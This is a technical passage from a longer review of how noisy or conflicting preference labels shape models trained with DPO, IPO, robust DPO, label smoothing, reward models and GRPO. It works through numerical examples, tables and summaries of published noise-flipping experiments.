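which always lies between 5% and 95%. They reasoned that people make errors at a constant rate, however much better one clip is. The plain Bradley–Terry model instead predicts that errors disappear as the reward gap grows.

This change reduces the effect of a misclick on an obvious pair. If the model has a gap of 5 in favor of one clip and a label favors the other, the modified loss on that label is 2.9, compared with 5.0 for the plain loss, and the gradient that shrinks the gap is only about a tenth as large.

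Assuming noise also makes the learned reward more decisive, because the same votes produce a larger reward gap. To predict a 70/30 vote, the logistic term must equal 0.722, so the gap is 0.96 instead of 0.85. A 90/10 vote gives 2.83 instead of 2.20, and a 95/5 vote gives an infinite gap, because the assumed random answers account for all the dissent. Only part of this effect reached the policy, since Christiano and colleagues rescaled the rewards to a constant standard deviation before using them. Rescaling removes a uniform increase in the gaps, but the gaps for lopsided votes still grow relative to those for close votes.

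### Smoothing and correction move the target in opposite directions

Label smoothing puts the assumed noise into the label instead of the prediction. Eric Mitchell applied it to DPO in a 2023 note, under the name conservative DPO. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, restate its loss for one label as

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\ln\sigma(m) \;-\; \varepsilon\ln\sigma(-m)$$

where *m* is the DPO margin in favor of the recorded winner and ε is now the assumed noise. Each label counts as 1 − ε of a vote for the recorded winner and ε of a vote for the other answer. With 70 labels for coffee, 30 for tea and an assumed noise of 0.1, coffee gets 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 30 = 66 votes and tea gets 34. The loss is then lowest at a margin of ln(66/34), or 0.66, compared with 0.85 for plain DPO.

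Smoothing is poorly suited to recovering what labelers meant, because it shifts the labels in the same direction as the noise. Suppose the vote was 75/25 before 10% of the labels were flipped. The flips would move it to 70/30, and smoothing would then move it to 66/34, just as flipping another 10% of the labels would.

Chowdhury and colleagues designed a loss that moves the target back toward the original vote. Writing L(*m*) for the plain loss −ln σ(*m*), their robust DPO loss is

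$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(m)-\varepsilon\,L(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

It subtracts the loss on the reversed label, where smoothing adds it. If the assumed noise rate is right, a correct label is recorded unchanged with probability 1 − ε and reversed with probability ε. Averaged over both cases, the L(−*m*) terms cancel and the L(*m*) terms add up to ((1 − ε)² − ε²)L(*m*)/(1 − 2ε), which equals L(*m*). The average loss on noisy labels is therefore the same as the plain loss on clean ones. For the drink vote, the loss is lowest at a margin of ln 3, or about 1.10, which matches a 75/25 split.

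Putting a 10% flip rate into the predicted probability, as Christiano and colleagues did with 5%, leads to the same target, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.7. Chowdhury and colleagues call this approach biased because the average value of its loss differs from the clean loss. However, *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model trained this way has the same optimum as one trained on clean labels, provided the flip rates are correct.

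The table shows the results for the drink vote with an assumed noise rate of 0.1 and a reference policy that suggests coffee and tea equally often.

| Loss | Target margin | Coffee at β = 1 | Coffee at β = 0.1 | Odds of coffee at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 0.66 | 66% | 99.87% | 760 to 1 |
| Plain DPO | 0.85 | 70% | 99.98% | 4,783 to 1 |
| Noise correction | 1.10 | 75% | 99.998% | 59,049 to 1 |

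At β = 1, the choice of loss changes coffee's share by up to nine percentage points. At β = 0.1, all three policies suggest coffee more than 99.8% of the time, because the exponent 1/β is now 10 and has a much larger effect than the adjustment. Smoothing would need an assumed noise rate of about 45% to bring coffee down to 70% at this β.

### When a pair has one label or a unanimous vote

A pair with a single label always has a unanimous vote, which gives plain DPO an infinite target margin and a reward model an infinite gap. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of an answer that 80% of people prefer. With three labels, there is a 51% chance that all of them favor it. If they all do, the best policy for that data never gives the other answer, however large the KL penalty β is, because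 an infinite margin divided by β is still infinite.

They suggest that training a separate reward model has protected developers from this problem. Developers regularize reward models, which keeps the learned gaps finite even when fitting the data exactly would require infinite ones. DPO loses this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

The losses differ most in how strongly a label keeps affecting training once the model has learned it. This strength is the rate at which the loss falls as the margin *m* moves toward the recorded winner. For plain DPO, the rate is σ(−*m*). Chowdhury and colleagues show that smoothing subtracts ε from this rate, while their correction adds ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.125 when the assumed noise rate ε is 0.1. In this table, a negative margin means the model favors the answer labeled as rejected.

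| Push from one label at a margin of | −5 | 0 | 2.20 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Label smoothing | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.09 |
| Noise correction (robust DPO) | 1.12 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Noise in the predicted probability | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

With smoothing, training stops increasing the margin at ln 9, or 2.20, and reduces it if it goes higher. At β = 1, this limit gives the preferred answer a 90% share. At β = 0.1, it gives odds of about 3.5 billion to 1, so the limit keeps the margin finite but does not keep the output varied.

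The corrected loss has no lower bound. For one label it is 0.69 at a margin of 0, −0.62 at a margin of 5 and −1.25 at a margin of 10, and the push toward a larger margin never drops below 0.125. If many labels cover the same pair, or the model treats similar prompts alike, coffee labels and tea labels push in opposite directions and the margin settles at 1.10. If the model memorizes a prompt that has only one label, no opposing label stops the margin from growing. The theoretical guarantee for robust DPO avoids this case by assuming a bound on the policy's parameters. In practice, training usually ends while margins are still finite, so the model's decisiveness depends partly on when the developer stops training.

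Putting the noise into the predicted probability also gives a single label an infinite target, but the gradient fades to zero as the model moves toward it, and with a 10% noise rate the loss never falls below −ln 0.9. A label that contradicts a confident model has almost no effect on training. This is useful when the label is a mistake, but it makes a confident error by the model harder to correct.

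### Setting a finite margin with IPO

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace DPO's runaway margins to its use of log-odds as the reward. On that scale, raising an answer's win rate from 98% to 99.1% is worth as much as raising it from 50% to 70%. Their alternative, identity preference optimization or IPO, maximizes the win rate itself minus a KL penalty. A win rate can't exceed 1, so the reward for a unanimous vote stays finite and the penalty keeps its force. The resulting loss for one label is

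$$\left(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2,\qquad h=\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

where τ is the weight on the KL penalty, the role that β plays in DPO. In DPO's units, where the margin is the weight times *h*, a single label has a target of 0.5. When labels conflict, a squared loss is lowest at the average of their targets. For the drink vote, this is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.2.

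| Vote | DPO, β = 1 | IPO, τ = 1 | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51% | 50.2% | 59.9% | 52.5% |
| 70/30 | 70% | 55% | 99.98% | 88% |
| Unanimous | 100% | 62% | 100% | 99.3% |

IPO is much less decisive than DPO, although it doesn't assume any noise rate. It doesn't generally reproduce the vote split. At τ = 0.236, a policy trained on a 70/30 vote gives coffee 70% of the time, but one trained on a 90/10 vote gives the favorite only 84% of the time. A small enough τ still makes the policy nearly certain, because *h* is the margin divided by τ.

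Because *h* measures the change from the reference policy, a finite target can leave the trained model still favoring the wrong response if the reference policy strongly favors it. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that the target must be large enough to overcome the reference policy's preference. If the reference policy suggests tea nine times as often as coffee, a unanimous vote for coffee at τ = 1 raises coffee's share only from 10% to 15%. Coffee overtakes tea only if τ is below about 0.23.

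Chowdhury and colleagues note that developers can also apply their correction to IPO. Working through the algebra for one label gives a target of 0.5/(1 − 2ε), or 0.625 at an assumed noise of 0.1. The correction still makes the model more decisive, but the target stays finite. The unbounded loss in robust DPO therefore comes from applying the correction to a logistic loss.

### Labels with a degree of confidence

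Smoothing assigns the same doubt to every label. A soft label instead records a probability *q* for each pair, which could come from a vote share, a strength rating or an AI judge's confidence. The usual loss replaces 1 − ε with *q*:

$$-q\ln\sigma(m)-(1-q)\ln\sigma(-m)$$

The target is the log-odds of *q*. A single record with *q* = 0.7 has the same target, 0.85, as a hundred votes split 70/30. This removes the problem of unanimous single labels if *q* is accurate. Cohere used targets of this type to train the reward model for Command A.

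Geometric averaging uses the same *q* differently. It replaces each answer's probability in the DPO loss with a weighted geometric mean of both answers' probabilities. The preferred answer gets weights of *q* and 1 − *q*, and the other answer gets the same weights reversed. Taking logarithms turns the weighted means into weighted sums, and the difference between the two sums is the original margin times 2*q* − 1. The loss becomes

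$$-\ln\sigma\big((2q-1)\,m\big)$$

At *q* = 0.7, the initial push under geometric averaging is 0.2, the same as under the ordinary soft-label loss and less than half that of plain DPO. The ordinary soft-label push falls to zero at a margin of 0.85, but the push from geometric averaging is still 0.17 there. Under geometric averaging, only an exact tie, with *q* = 0.5, gets no push. The method therefore slows learning on contested pairs without giving them a finite target, and a long enough training run could still turn a 70/30 label into a near-certain answer.

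When developers lack a separate confidence for each label, they can estimate one from the model's own predictions. In *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024) sort predictions into bins by confidence. They set each bin's smoothing rate to the fraction of its labels that contradicted the model's favored answer. They justify smoothing as a way to reduce variance. One vote is a poor estimate of a 70/30 split, and smoothing makes the estimate vary less from one labeler to the next but biases it toward 50/50.

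The bias is large on divided pairs. Huang and colleagues prove that the predicted probability for a pair settles at *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is also the rate at which two randomly chosen labelers agree. A 90/10 vote becomes 82/18, and a 70/30 vote becomes 58/42, with a target margin of only 0.32. At β = 0.1, that margin still leads the policy to suggest coffee 96% of the time. In simulated logistic regression with few examples, one version of this smoothing lowered the average loss on new data, but the simulations set the smoothing rates from the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know.

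### When the assumed rate is wrong

An assumed noise rate that is too high affects smoothing and correction very differently. The table gives the target margin for the same 70/30 vote under several assumptions.

| Assumed noise | Smoothing | Correction | Split implied by the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 70/30 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 72/28 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 1.10 | 75/25 |
| 0.2 | 0.49 | 1.61 | 83/17 |
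| 0.3 | 0.32 | Infinite | 100/0 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | Infinite | None |

Too much smoothing moves the model's probabilities closer to even, but coffee stays ahead for any assumed noise rate below 0.5. With too much correction, the minority preference disappears altogether. At an assumed rate of 0.3, all 30 tea votes count as labeling errors. At 0.4, the assumed flips alone would produce more tea votes than the labels contain, so no split of opinion fits the labels and the average loss has no lower bound.

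This also happens at moderate noise rates when the vote is lopsided. An assumed noise rate of 0.1 implies that even a unanimous group would produce a 90/10 vote, so the correction pushes the model's margin toward infinity on every pair with a vote of 90/10 or more.

Assuming a noise rate that is too low corrects only part of the effect of the noise. If everyone prefers coffee and 20% of labels are flipped, the labels split 80/20. Correcting for a rate of 10% gives 87.5/12.5, which is closer to the true 100/0 than the 80/20 the plain loss would give. So a developer who wants to correct for noise but isn't sure of the rate is safer guessing low than high.

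Published figures can lead people to assume too high a noise rate. *ROPO* (2024) cites reports of 20% to 40% noise in preference data, but it counts ambiguous preferences as noise along with incorrect ones. If someone set the rate to 30%, the corrected loss would treat the minority in a 70/30 split entirely as noise, even if all of its members firmly preferred tea, and the votes alone wouldn't reveal the mistake.

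Chowdhury and colleagues didn't know the true flip rate of HH-RLHF, so they tried assumed rates from 0.1 to 0.4. With a rate of 0.1, the trained policy's margin favored the labeled winner most often on new pairs. At that rate, the correction improved a GPT-2 model's win rate by 24%, compared with 22% for plain DPO and 18% for smoothing. Comparing margins on new pairs is a reasonable way to choose a setting for better answers, but it checks only the order of the two answers. It doesn't show whether the margins are the right size, and the chosen rate of 0.1 isn't an estimate of how many labels were wrong.

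### Estimating noise pair by pair

A single assumed noise rate can't fit both an obvious comparison and a confusing one. Several recent methods estimate how trustworthy each label is during training and adjust its effect on the margin. *RE-PO* alternates between two steps. It computes the probability that each label is correct, given the model's current predictions and the labeler's estimated reliability, then trains the model with those probabilities as weights.

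Bayes' rule gives these weights. Suppose a labeler is right 90% of the time. If the model gives the labeled winner a 70% chance, the label is correct with probability 0.63/(0.63 + 0.03), or 95%. If the model gives it only a 10% chance, that probability falls to 50%. The push on the margin then equals the weight minus σ(*m*), the same as when the noise is put into the predicted probability. The weights therefore reduce the influence of labels to which the model assigns a low probability. On a single label that matches the model's prediction, the weight always exceeds the current predicted probability, so the margin keeps rising slowly.

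RE-PO provably recovers the labelers' true reliability if the model is perfectly calibrated and the data are unlimited. Perfect calibration isn't guaranteed in real training, partly because noisy labels could disrupt it.

Xu and colleagues estimate a flip rate for each pair from the answers' lengths, how predictable their text is, and the current margin. They use this estimate to compute the predicted probability of the label. At a margin of 0, a label pushes the model with a strength of 0.5 in plain DPO, but only 0.1 in their method if its estimated flip rate is 0.4. At a flip rate of 0.5, the label has no effect. At 0.7, the strength is −0.2, so the model trains toward the answer that the labeler rejected.

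They tested the method on labels they had flipped according to a simulated pattern, limiting the estimator to the length features. On one dataset, its estimated flip rates correlated at 0.94 with the true ones. With 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback flipped, the trained Pythia-1B policy still favored the right answer on 71% of clean test pairs, compared with 54% for the best competing method. With the original labels, it reached 73%, compared with 68% for plain DPO, but its written answers won no more often.

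The simulated flips were systematic, which makes them easier to learn than occasional lapses of attention. On real data, an estimator that uses length to predict errors could also learn to treat a preference for short answers as a flip and reverse the label, a problem the simulation leaves out. Labelers in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 disagree about length more often than anything else, mostly because their tastes differ.

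Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, add a third possibility, that neither answer is clearly better. Their method gives each label three weights that add up to 1, for a clean label, a flipped label and a tie. It computes the weights from the pair's margin, measured in standard deviations above or below a running average over recent pairs. A margin well above average raises the clean weight, one well below average raises the flip weight, and one close to average raises the tie weight. The three losses are

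$$L_{\text{clean}}=-\ln\sigma(m),\qquad L_{\text{flip}}=-\ln\sigma(-m),\qquad L_{\text{tie}}=\ln\big(1+e^{|m|}\big)$$

The tie loss is lowest at a margin of 0. When the margin is positive, the tie loss equals the flip loss, so both push the margin down by the same amount. At 0, the tie loss stops pushing, while the flip loss keeps pushing the margin toward the other answer. If the weights stayed fixed and the clean weight were above one half, the combined loss would be lowest where σ(*m*) equals the clean weight. A clean weight of 0.9 would cap the margin at 2.20, as does smoothing with an assumed noise of 0.1.

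In practice, the weights change with the margin, so the cap on the margin can rise as the margin grows. To limit this feedback, Cho and colleagues start with plain DPO and blend in the new loss later, only to the extent that one of the three weights dominates.

The method judges margins against the average, and some margins are always below average, so it treats some labels as suspect even in clean data. In one test, Cho and colleagues flipped labels on hard pairs. When they flipped 5% of the labels, the flip weight was the largest of the three weights on 26% of all pairs. It averaged 0.07 on the flipped labels and 0.28 on the rest, although it should have been higher on the flipped ones. When they flipped 30%, the averages were 0.55 and 0.43. Detection worked better in a separate test with 20% of labels flipped, where the flip weight averaged 0.47 on flipped labels and 0.20 on the others.

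Cho and colleagues also compared the tie weights with actual disagreement among labelers in MultiPref. The average weight was 0.081 on pairs where labelers were unanimous, 0.090 where they were divided and 0.100 where most of them had called the pair a tie. These averages rise in the expected order and the differences are statistically clear, but they are so small that a divided vote would hardly change how the method treats a pair.

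The full method produced better answers than plain DPO. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, a reward model judged its answers better in 59% of comparisons, averaged over four test sets. The win rate fell to 52% without the flip loss and to 58% without the tie loss, so most of the gain came from reversing labels. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged a larger model's answers, the method won 57% of comparisons on one test set and 61% on another.

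These win rates show that the method can produce better answers, but not that its margins reflect how labelers split. The experiments used β = 0.01, so the policy's log-odds would have to change by 220 for the margin to reach its cap of 2.20. One pass over the data with a small adapter is unlikely to move a model that far, so the length of training limits how decisive the policy becomes far more than the noise estimate does.

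## Experiments that flip preference labels on purpose

Researchers can set the flip rate by starting with labels they treat as correct and reversing a chosen share of them. In these experiments, noise consistently makes tuned models worse, slowly at first and faster as the flip rate nears 50%. But almost all of the experiments assess the quality of a policy's answers, which is a poor measure of how random the answers are.

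### Three kinds of noise at controlled rates

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran an early controlled study, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They replaced human labelers with a gold reward model, whose scores counted as the truth. The gold model was a version of T5-XXL (11 billion parameters) that they had trained on human preference labels. The policy was T5-Large (770 million parameters), which learned to summarize Reddit posts in one set of experiments and to give helpful answers in conversations in the other.

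For each prompt, the researchers sampled eight answers from the policy and formed four pairs. A simulated labeler then compared the two answers in each pair, with one of three kinds of noise. Random noise flipped the correct label with a fixed probability. Stochastic noise followed the Bradley–Terry model with a temperature γ, so pairs of similar quality got more wrong labels. Gaussian noise added a random error to each answer's gold score before the comparison, as if an inaccurate reward model had supplied the labels.

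Each kind of noise was adjusted to give error rates from 5% to 50%, and the policy was trained with DPO at β = 0.5. The win rate was the share of new prompts on which the gold reward model scored the trained policy's answer above the original policy's.

Below 30% noise, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, another 10 points lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The three kinds of noise were about equally harmful at the same error rate. Most of the real-world error rates that Gao and colleagues collected lie between 20% and 40%, just below the range where the win rate fell fastest.

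Even at 45% noise, the tuned policy won more than half of its comparisons. At 50% noise, where the labels contain no information, it won fewer than half, so tuning had made it worse. In theory, evenly split labels leave a policy the same as its reference, which would give a win rate of 50%. The policy probably fell below that because it fit chance patterns in the labels.

This study defines noise broadly. The researchers set γ to 0.9 to get 20% wrong labels on summaries, and to 1.06 to get 30% in conversations. A labeler who fits the standard Bradley–Terry assumption perfectly (γ = 1) would therefore count as wrong on more than 20% of the summary pairs and almost 30% of the conversation pairs. Under this definition, all 30 tea votes in a 70/30 split count as errors.

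Gao and colleagues also tried to reduce the damage. A stronger KL penalty didn't help in general, and it lowered win rates for two kinds of noise on summaries, probably because the penalty limits useful changes as well as harmful ones. Raising the dropout rate, which randomly switches off more of the network during training, did significant harm.

Filtering out pairs with close gold scores worked better. The researchers kept only pairs where the Bradley–Terry model gave the better answer a probability above some threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, they discarded more than half the pairs, yet win rates rose under stochastic and Gaussian noise. Filtering didn't help with random flips, which are as common on obvious pairs as on close ones. Developers can't copy this filter exactly, because they have no gold reward model. The filter also removes the near-ties, from which a policy could learn that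 two answers are about equally good.

### Why the damage speeds up

Flipping labels at a rate of ε multiplies a vote's distance from 50/50 by 1 − 2ε, so finding the majority on a close pair takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels.

| Flip rate | Remaining distance from an even vote | Labels needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times |
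| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
| 45% | 10% | 100 times |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

A large dataset has more labels than it needs when 20% of them are flipped, but raising the flip rate from 40% to 45% makes each label a quarter as useful.

Im and Li (2025) proved in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* that trained policies follow a similar pattern. They bound the error rate, which is the share of new pairs on which the policy's margin favors the wrong answer. The bound covers DPO, IPO and related losses after a limited number of training steps, which is closer to practice than a result about the optimum.

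They assume a simple task in which every prompt has the same two possible answers, each one token long. The model represents prompts as points on a sphere in *d* dimensions. Prompts for which the first answer is better form one cluster, and the rest form another. If *c* measures how tightly each cluster is concentrated and *N* is the number of labels, the error rate is, with high probability, at most a constant times

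$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,c^2}{5(2+c)}\right)\qquad\text{as long as}\qquad \varepsilon \le \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+c}{c}\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N}}\right)$$

The flip rate matters only through the condition on the right, which gets easier to meet as *N* grows. In 512 dimensions, the exponent in the bound on the left is −34 at a concentration of 1, so there are almost no errors. At a concentration of 1/8, the exponent is −0.75 and the bound guarantees almost nothing. For loosely grouped data, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², the factor in the table. Near ε = 0.5, the expected error rate rises almost linearly toward one half.

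To test the theory on real models, Im and Li wanted data with few errors to begin with. They used two sets of statements that Anthropic wrote to test models for particular attitudes, rather than HH-RLHF, which they describe as already containing 25–30% noise. One set concerned a desire to remove safety precautions, and the other a willingness to make "acausal trades", or deals between parties that cannot influence each other. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on each set with flip rates from 0 to 50%.

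The distance between the centers of the two clusters was 18.3 for acausal trades and 5.1 for safety precautions. Accuracy on acausal trades remained stable up to higher flip rates, while accuracy on safety precautions soon began to decline steadily. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the clusters more widely and withstood noise better, and a smaller model did worse on both measures. Results were similar when the noise followed the Bradley–Terry model.

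A model can therefore stay accurate despite many flipped labels on a distinction it already represents clearly. But accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin, so a policy that gives the right answer with 51% probability counts as just as accurate as one that always gives it.

### Flips on top of existing errors

Later experiments used larger policies and real preference data. *ROPO* reports DPO win rates, with GPT-4 as the judge, against an older OpenAI model on the two conversation datasets (UltraFeedback and Alpaca Comparison) and against the dataset's preferred summaries on summarization. Because the opponents differ, win rates are comparable within a row but not always between rows.

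| Policy and dataset | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 69.8% | 68.3% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-7B, summaries | 63.0% | 56.8% | 49.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | 60.5% | 56.2% | 54.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 51.1% | 46.1% | 44.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, summaries | 56.8% | 42.4% | 35.2% |

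Flipping 40% of the labels lowered performance by 4 to 22 points. The paper suggests that performance fell most on summaries because judging them is more objective. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) found an even smaller decline on a dataset of everyday plans, where DPO's win rate fell from 83.0% with 10% of labels flipped to 79.6% with 30%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that some policies also tolerate flipped rewards on mathematics problems.

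Real data already contains errors, so the column without added flips is not a clean baseline. If the existing error rate is η, adding flips at a rate of ε brings it to η + ε − 2ηε. The increase is smaller than ε because some added flips correct existing errors. With 25% existing errors, adding 20% flips gives an error rate of 35%, and adding 40% gives 45%.

Longer training made the damage worse. With 20% of the summary labels flipped, Mistral-7B's win rate was 56.8% after one pass over the data and 48.6% after three. This drop is consistent with the model memorizing individual wrong labels.

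### Noisy labelers and over-optimization

Noise can also change how far a developer can optimize a learned reward before the model gets worse. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built simulated labelers so that researchers could try out training methods cheaply. When they trained on human labels, win rates rose and then fell as they optimized the learned reward harder. This decline is called over-optimization, and it happens because the learned reward is an imperfect stand-in for real quality. Labels from a single GPT-4 prompt were consistent but gave misleading results, because win rates never fell.

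The researchers reproduced the human pattern by making the labelers less reliable. They used 13 labelers built from three OpenAI models and flipped 25% of the labels. To save money, they flipped them by replacing half of all the labels with coin tosses, which are wrong half the time.

To find out which change mattered, they used best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* answers and returns the one with the highest learned reward. With 13 labelers but no flips, win rates kept rising as *n* grew. Adding flips caused most of the over-optimization. They tried flip rates of 0, 17.5%, 25% and 35%. The lowest rate that caused over-optimization was 25%, and the effect generally got stronger as the rate increased.

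Smaller reward gaps can't explain this result, because best-of-*n* uses only the order of the rewards. Random flips preserve that order when labels are unlimited, but this dataset had only 10,000 instructions. With so few labels, flips make the reward model rank some answers wrongly, and a larger *n* makes the sample more likely to include an answer the model badly overrates.

People then compared several policies with an older OpenAI model, Davinci003. The policy before preference tuning won 44% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the win rate was 43% with the noisy simulated labels, 50% with the consistent GPT-4 labels, and 55% with human labels. The human labels gave the best result despite being far less consistent than GPT-4's. A single human label differed from the majority of other human labels 35% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-4 and 43% for the noisy simulation. Inconsistent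 labels can therefore train a better policy than consistent ones if they more closely reflect what people want.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* examines how much the best achievable quality improves with more labels. A gold reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled the data, and smaller reward models were trained on between 600 and 300,000 of these labels. With clean labels, the best gain in gold reward grew in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where *M* is the number of labels. Over this range, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ rises only from 2.5 to 3.6, so large increases in data bring modest improvements.

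With 33.6% of the labels changed, the same curve explained 95% of the variation for the smallest reward model, compared with 99% for clean labels. The proof for noisy labels compares each answer with many others and ranks answers by their share of wins, so that individual errors average out. A good fit concerns only the curve's shape, so noisy labels could still have led to less reward at every dataset size. This was also a mild kind of noise, because the researchers drew the labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which the reward model's loss assumes.

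Best-of-*n* experiments are poorly suited to studying decisiveness because noise can change which answers the method selects but not how selective it is. The standard formula for the policy's KL divergence from the reference, ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, depends only on *n*. The researchers in the scaling study also reweighted answers by the exponential of their learned reward, as in the formula for the best policy. Smaller gaps between rewards would then spread out the probabilities, but the researchers varied the strength of the reweighting and reported the best result, which hides any such effect.

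### The missing measurement of randomness

A win rate doesn't show whether a policy's errors are random or consistent. Suppose one policy always gives the worse answer on 30% of prompts and the better answer on the rest. Another gives the worse answer in 30% of samples on every prompt. Both choose the better answer 70% of the time, but the first has zero entropy per prompt and the second has 0.88 bits. A noisy policy might also perform poorly because it has barely moved from its reference policy.

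The closest evidence comes from reward models. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four preference datasets and trained reward models with up to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept 79% to 95% of their accuracy. A model that is right 65% of the time would keep 77% of its accuracy by guessing, so these figures overstate how well the models held up. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) used RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better answer. A model scored 80% when a quarter of its training labels were random, 72% when three quarters were, and 53% when all of them were.

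When Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, predicted probabilities moved toward 50%, as the shrinkage formula implies. For one model trained on UltraFeedback, the expected calibration error fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% of them flipped. The model had apparently been overconfident, and the noise happened to correct this, though enough noise would make it predict 50% for every pair.

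These results don't show how flipped labels affect the policy, because training divides the reward gap by β, so a reward model with small gaps can still produce a decisive policy. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reports that after DPO at β = 0.1 with 40% of labels flipped, the policy's KL divergence from the reference was 8.32, so the noise hadn't simply kept the policy close to the reference. Its win rate was 49.0%, down from 54.4% without added flips. But the high divergence doesn't show that the policy was decisive. KL divergence is cross-entropy minus entropy, so it can also be high when a policy produces varied text that is unlikely under the reference.

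No published study appears to have measured a policy's output entropy or diversity as the flip rate rises. The formula for the best policy does make a prediction. Suppose everyone prefers coffee to tea, the reference policy suggests both equally often, and each pair has many labels:

| Flip rate | Predicted entropy at β = 0.5 | Predicted entropy at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 10% | 0.10 | Under 0.001 |
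| 20% | 0.32 | Under 0.001 |
| 30% | 0.62 | 0.003 |
| 40% | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| 45% | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |

At β = 0.5, the value that Gao and colleagues used, the policy's entropy should rise steadily with label noise. At β = 0.1, it should stay negligible until the labels are nearly random. If each pair has only one label and the policy memorizes it, entropy should stay near zero at every flip rate, and the policy should give confident wrong answers on some prompts.

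An experiment could test this by reusing the design with a gold reward model and varying the flip rate, β and the number of labels per pair. Researchers would sample perhaps 100 answers per test prompt from each trained policy, then measure the entropy over the answers' meanings, the win rate and the divergence from the reference. They would also reword the prompts to expose memorization, because a policy that had memorized labels might firmly choose coffee for one wording and tea for another. To see whether noise has an effect of its own or only slows learning, they would compare these policies with ones trained on fewer, clean labels to the same win rates.

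The results would also apply to real disagreement, since flipping labels can produce the same anonymous votes as a real split between annotators, and the same votes should lead to the same policy.

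## Noisy and random rewards during reinforcement learning

When a developer first trains a reward model, conflicting labels can cancel out before they reach the policy. Errors can also enter later, when a checking program or an AI judge scores the policy's new answers during reinforcement learning. The program may reject a correct answer because of its format, or the judge may give the same answer two different grades. Each of these errors goes directly into a policy update. Details of the update rule that don't appear in the formula for the best policy then affect how decisive the model becomes.

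Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program compares a mathematical answer with a key or runs code against tests. A wrong reward in these tasks is a mistake, whereas preference labels may disagree because people's tastes differ. Developers use the same algorithms with learned reward models, so the update rules carry over to preference tuning, but the noise carries over less well. A trained reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so label noise reaches the policy as fixed differences in reward between answers. In many of these experiments, the noise is instead drawn anew for each answer.

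### Advantages, group normalization and clipping

In a policy gradient method, the policy writes several answers and each one receives a reward. Training then makes an answer more likely if its reward was better than expected, and less likely if it was worse. The difference from the expected reward is called the advantage. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second model to predict the expected reward. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each one with the average of the others. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular choice for reasoning models, subtracts the group's average and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

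$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose a group contains four coffee answers and four tea answers, and the reward model learned a gap of 0.85 between them from a 70/30 vote. The rewards lie 0.425 above and below the average, and the standard deviation is also 0.425, so dividing by it gives advantages of +1 and −1. After a 51/49 vote the gap would be 0.04, but the advantages would still be +1 and −1. The division removes the information about how close the vote was, and it also undoes any shrinkage of the gap caused by label noise.

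This changes where training ends up. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, restate a formula by Mroueh for the path of GRPO with a KL penalty. With two possible answers, fixed rewards and large groups, it implies that the policy settles where

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=\ln\frac{q_{\text{ref}}}{1-q_{\text{ref}}}+\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

Here *q* is the probability of coffee, and $q_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the reference policy. The equation no longer contains the reward gap, so if the reference policy is evenly split and β = 2, *q* settles at 76% whether 51% or 99% of labelers preferred coffee. At β = 1 the equation has no solution and *q* climbs toward 100%, whereas the standard objective would have reproduced either vote exactly. The effect is less extreme in real groups, because their answers also differ in wording and quality, which adds to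 the standard deviation. A near-tie over drinks may therefore remain a small part of the total.

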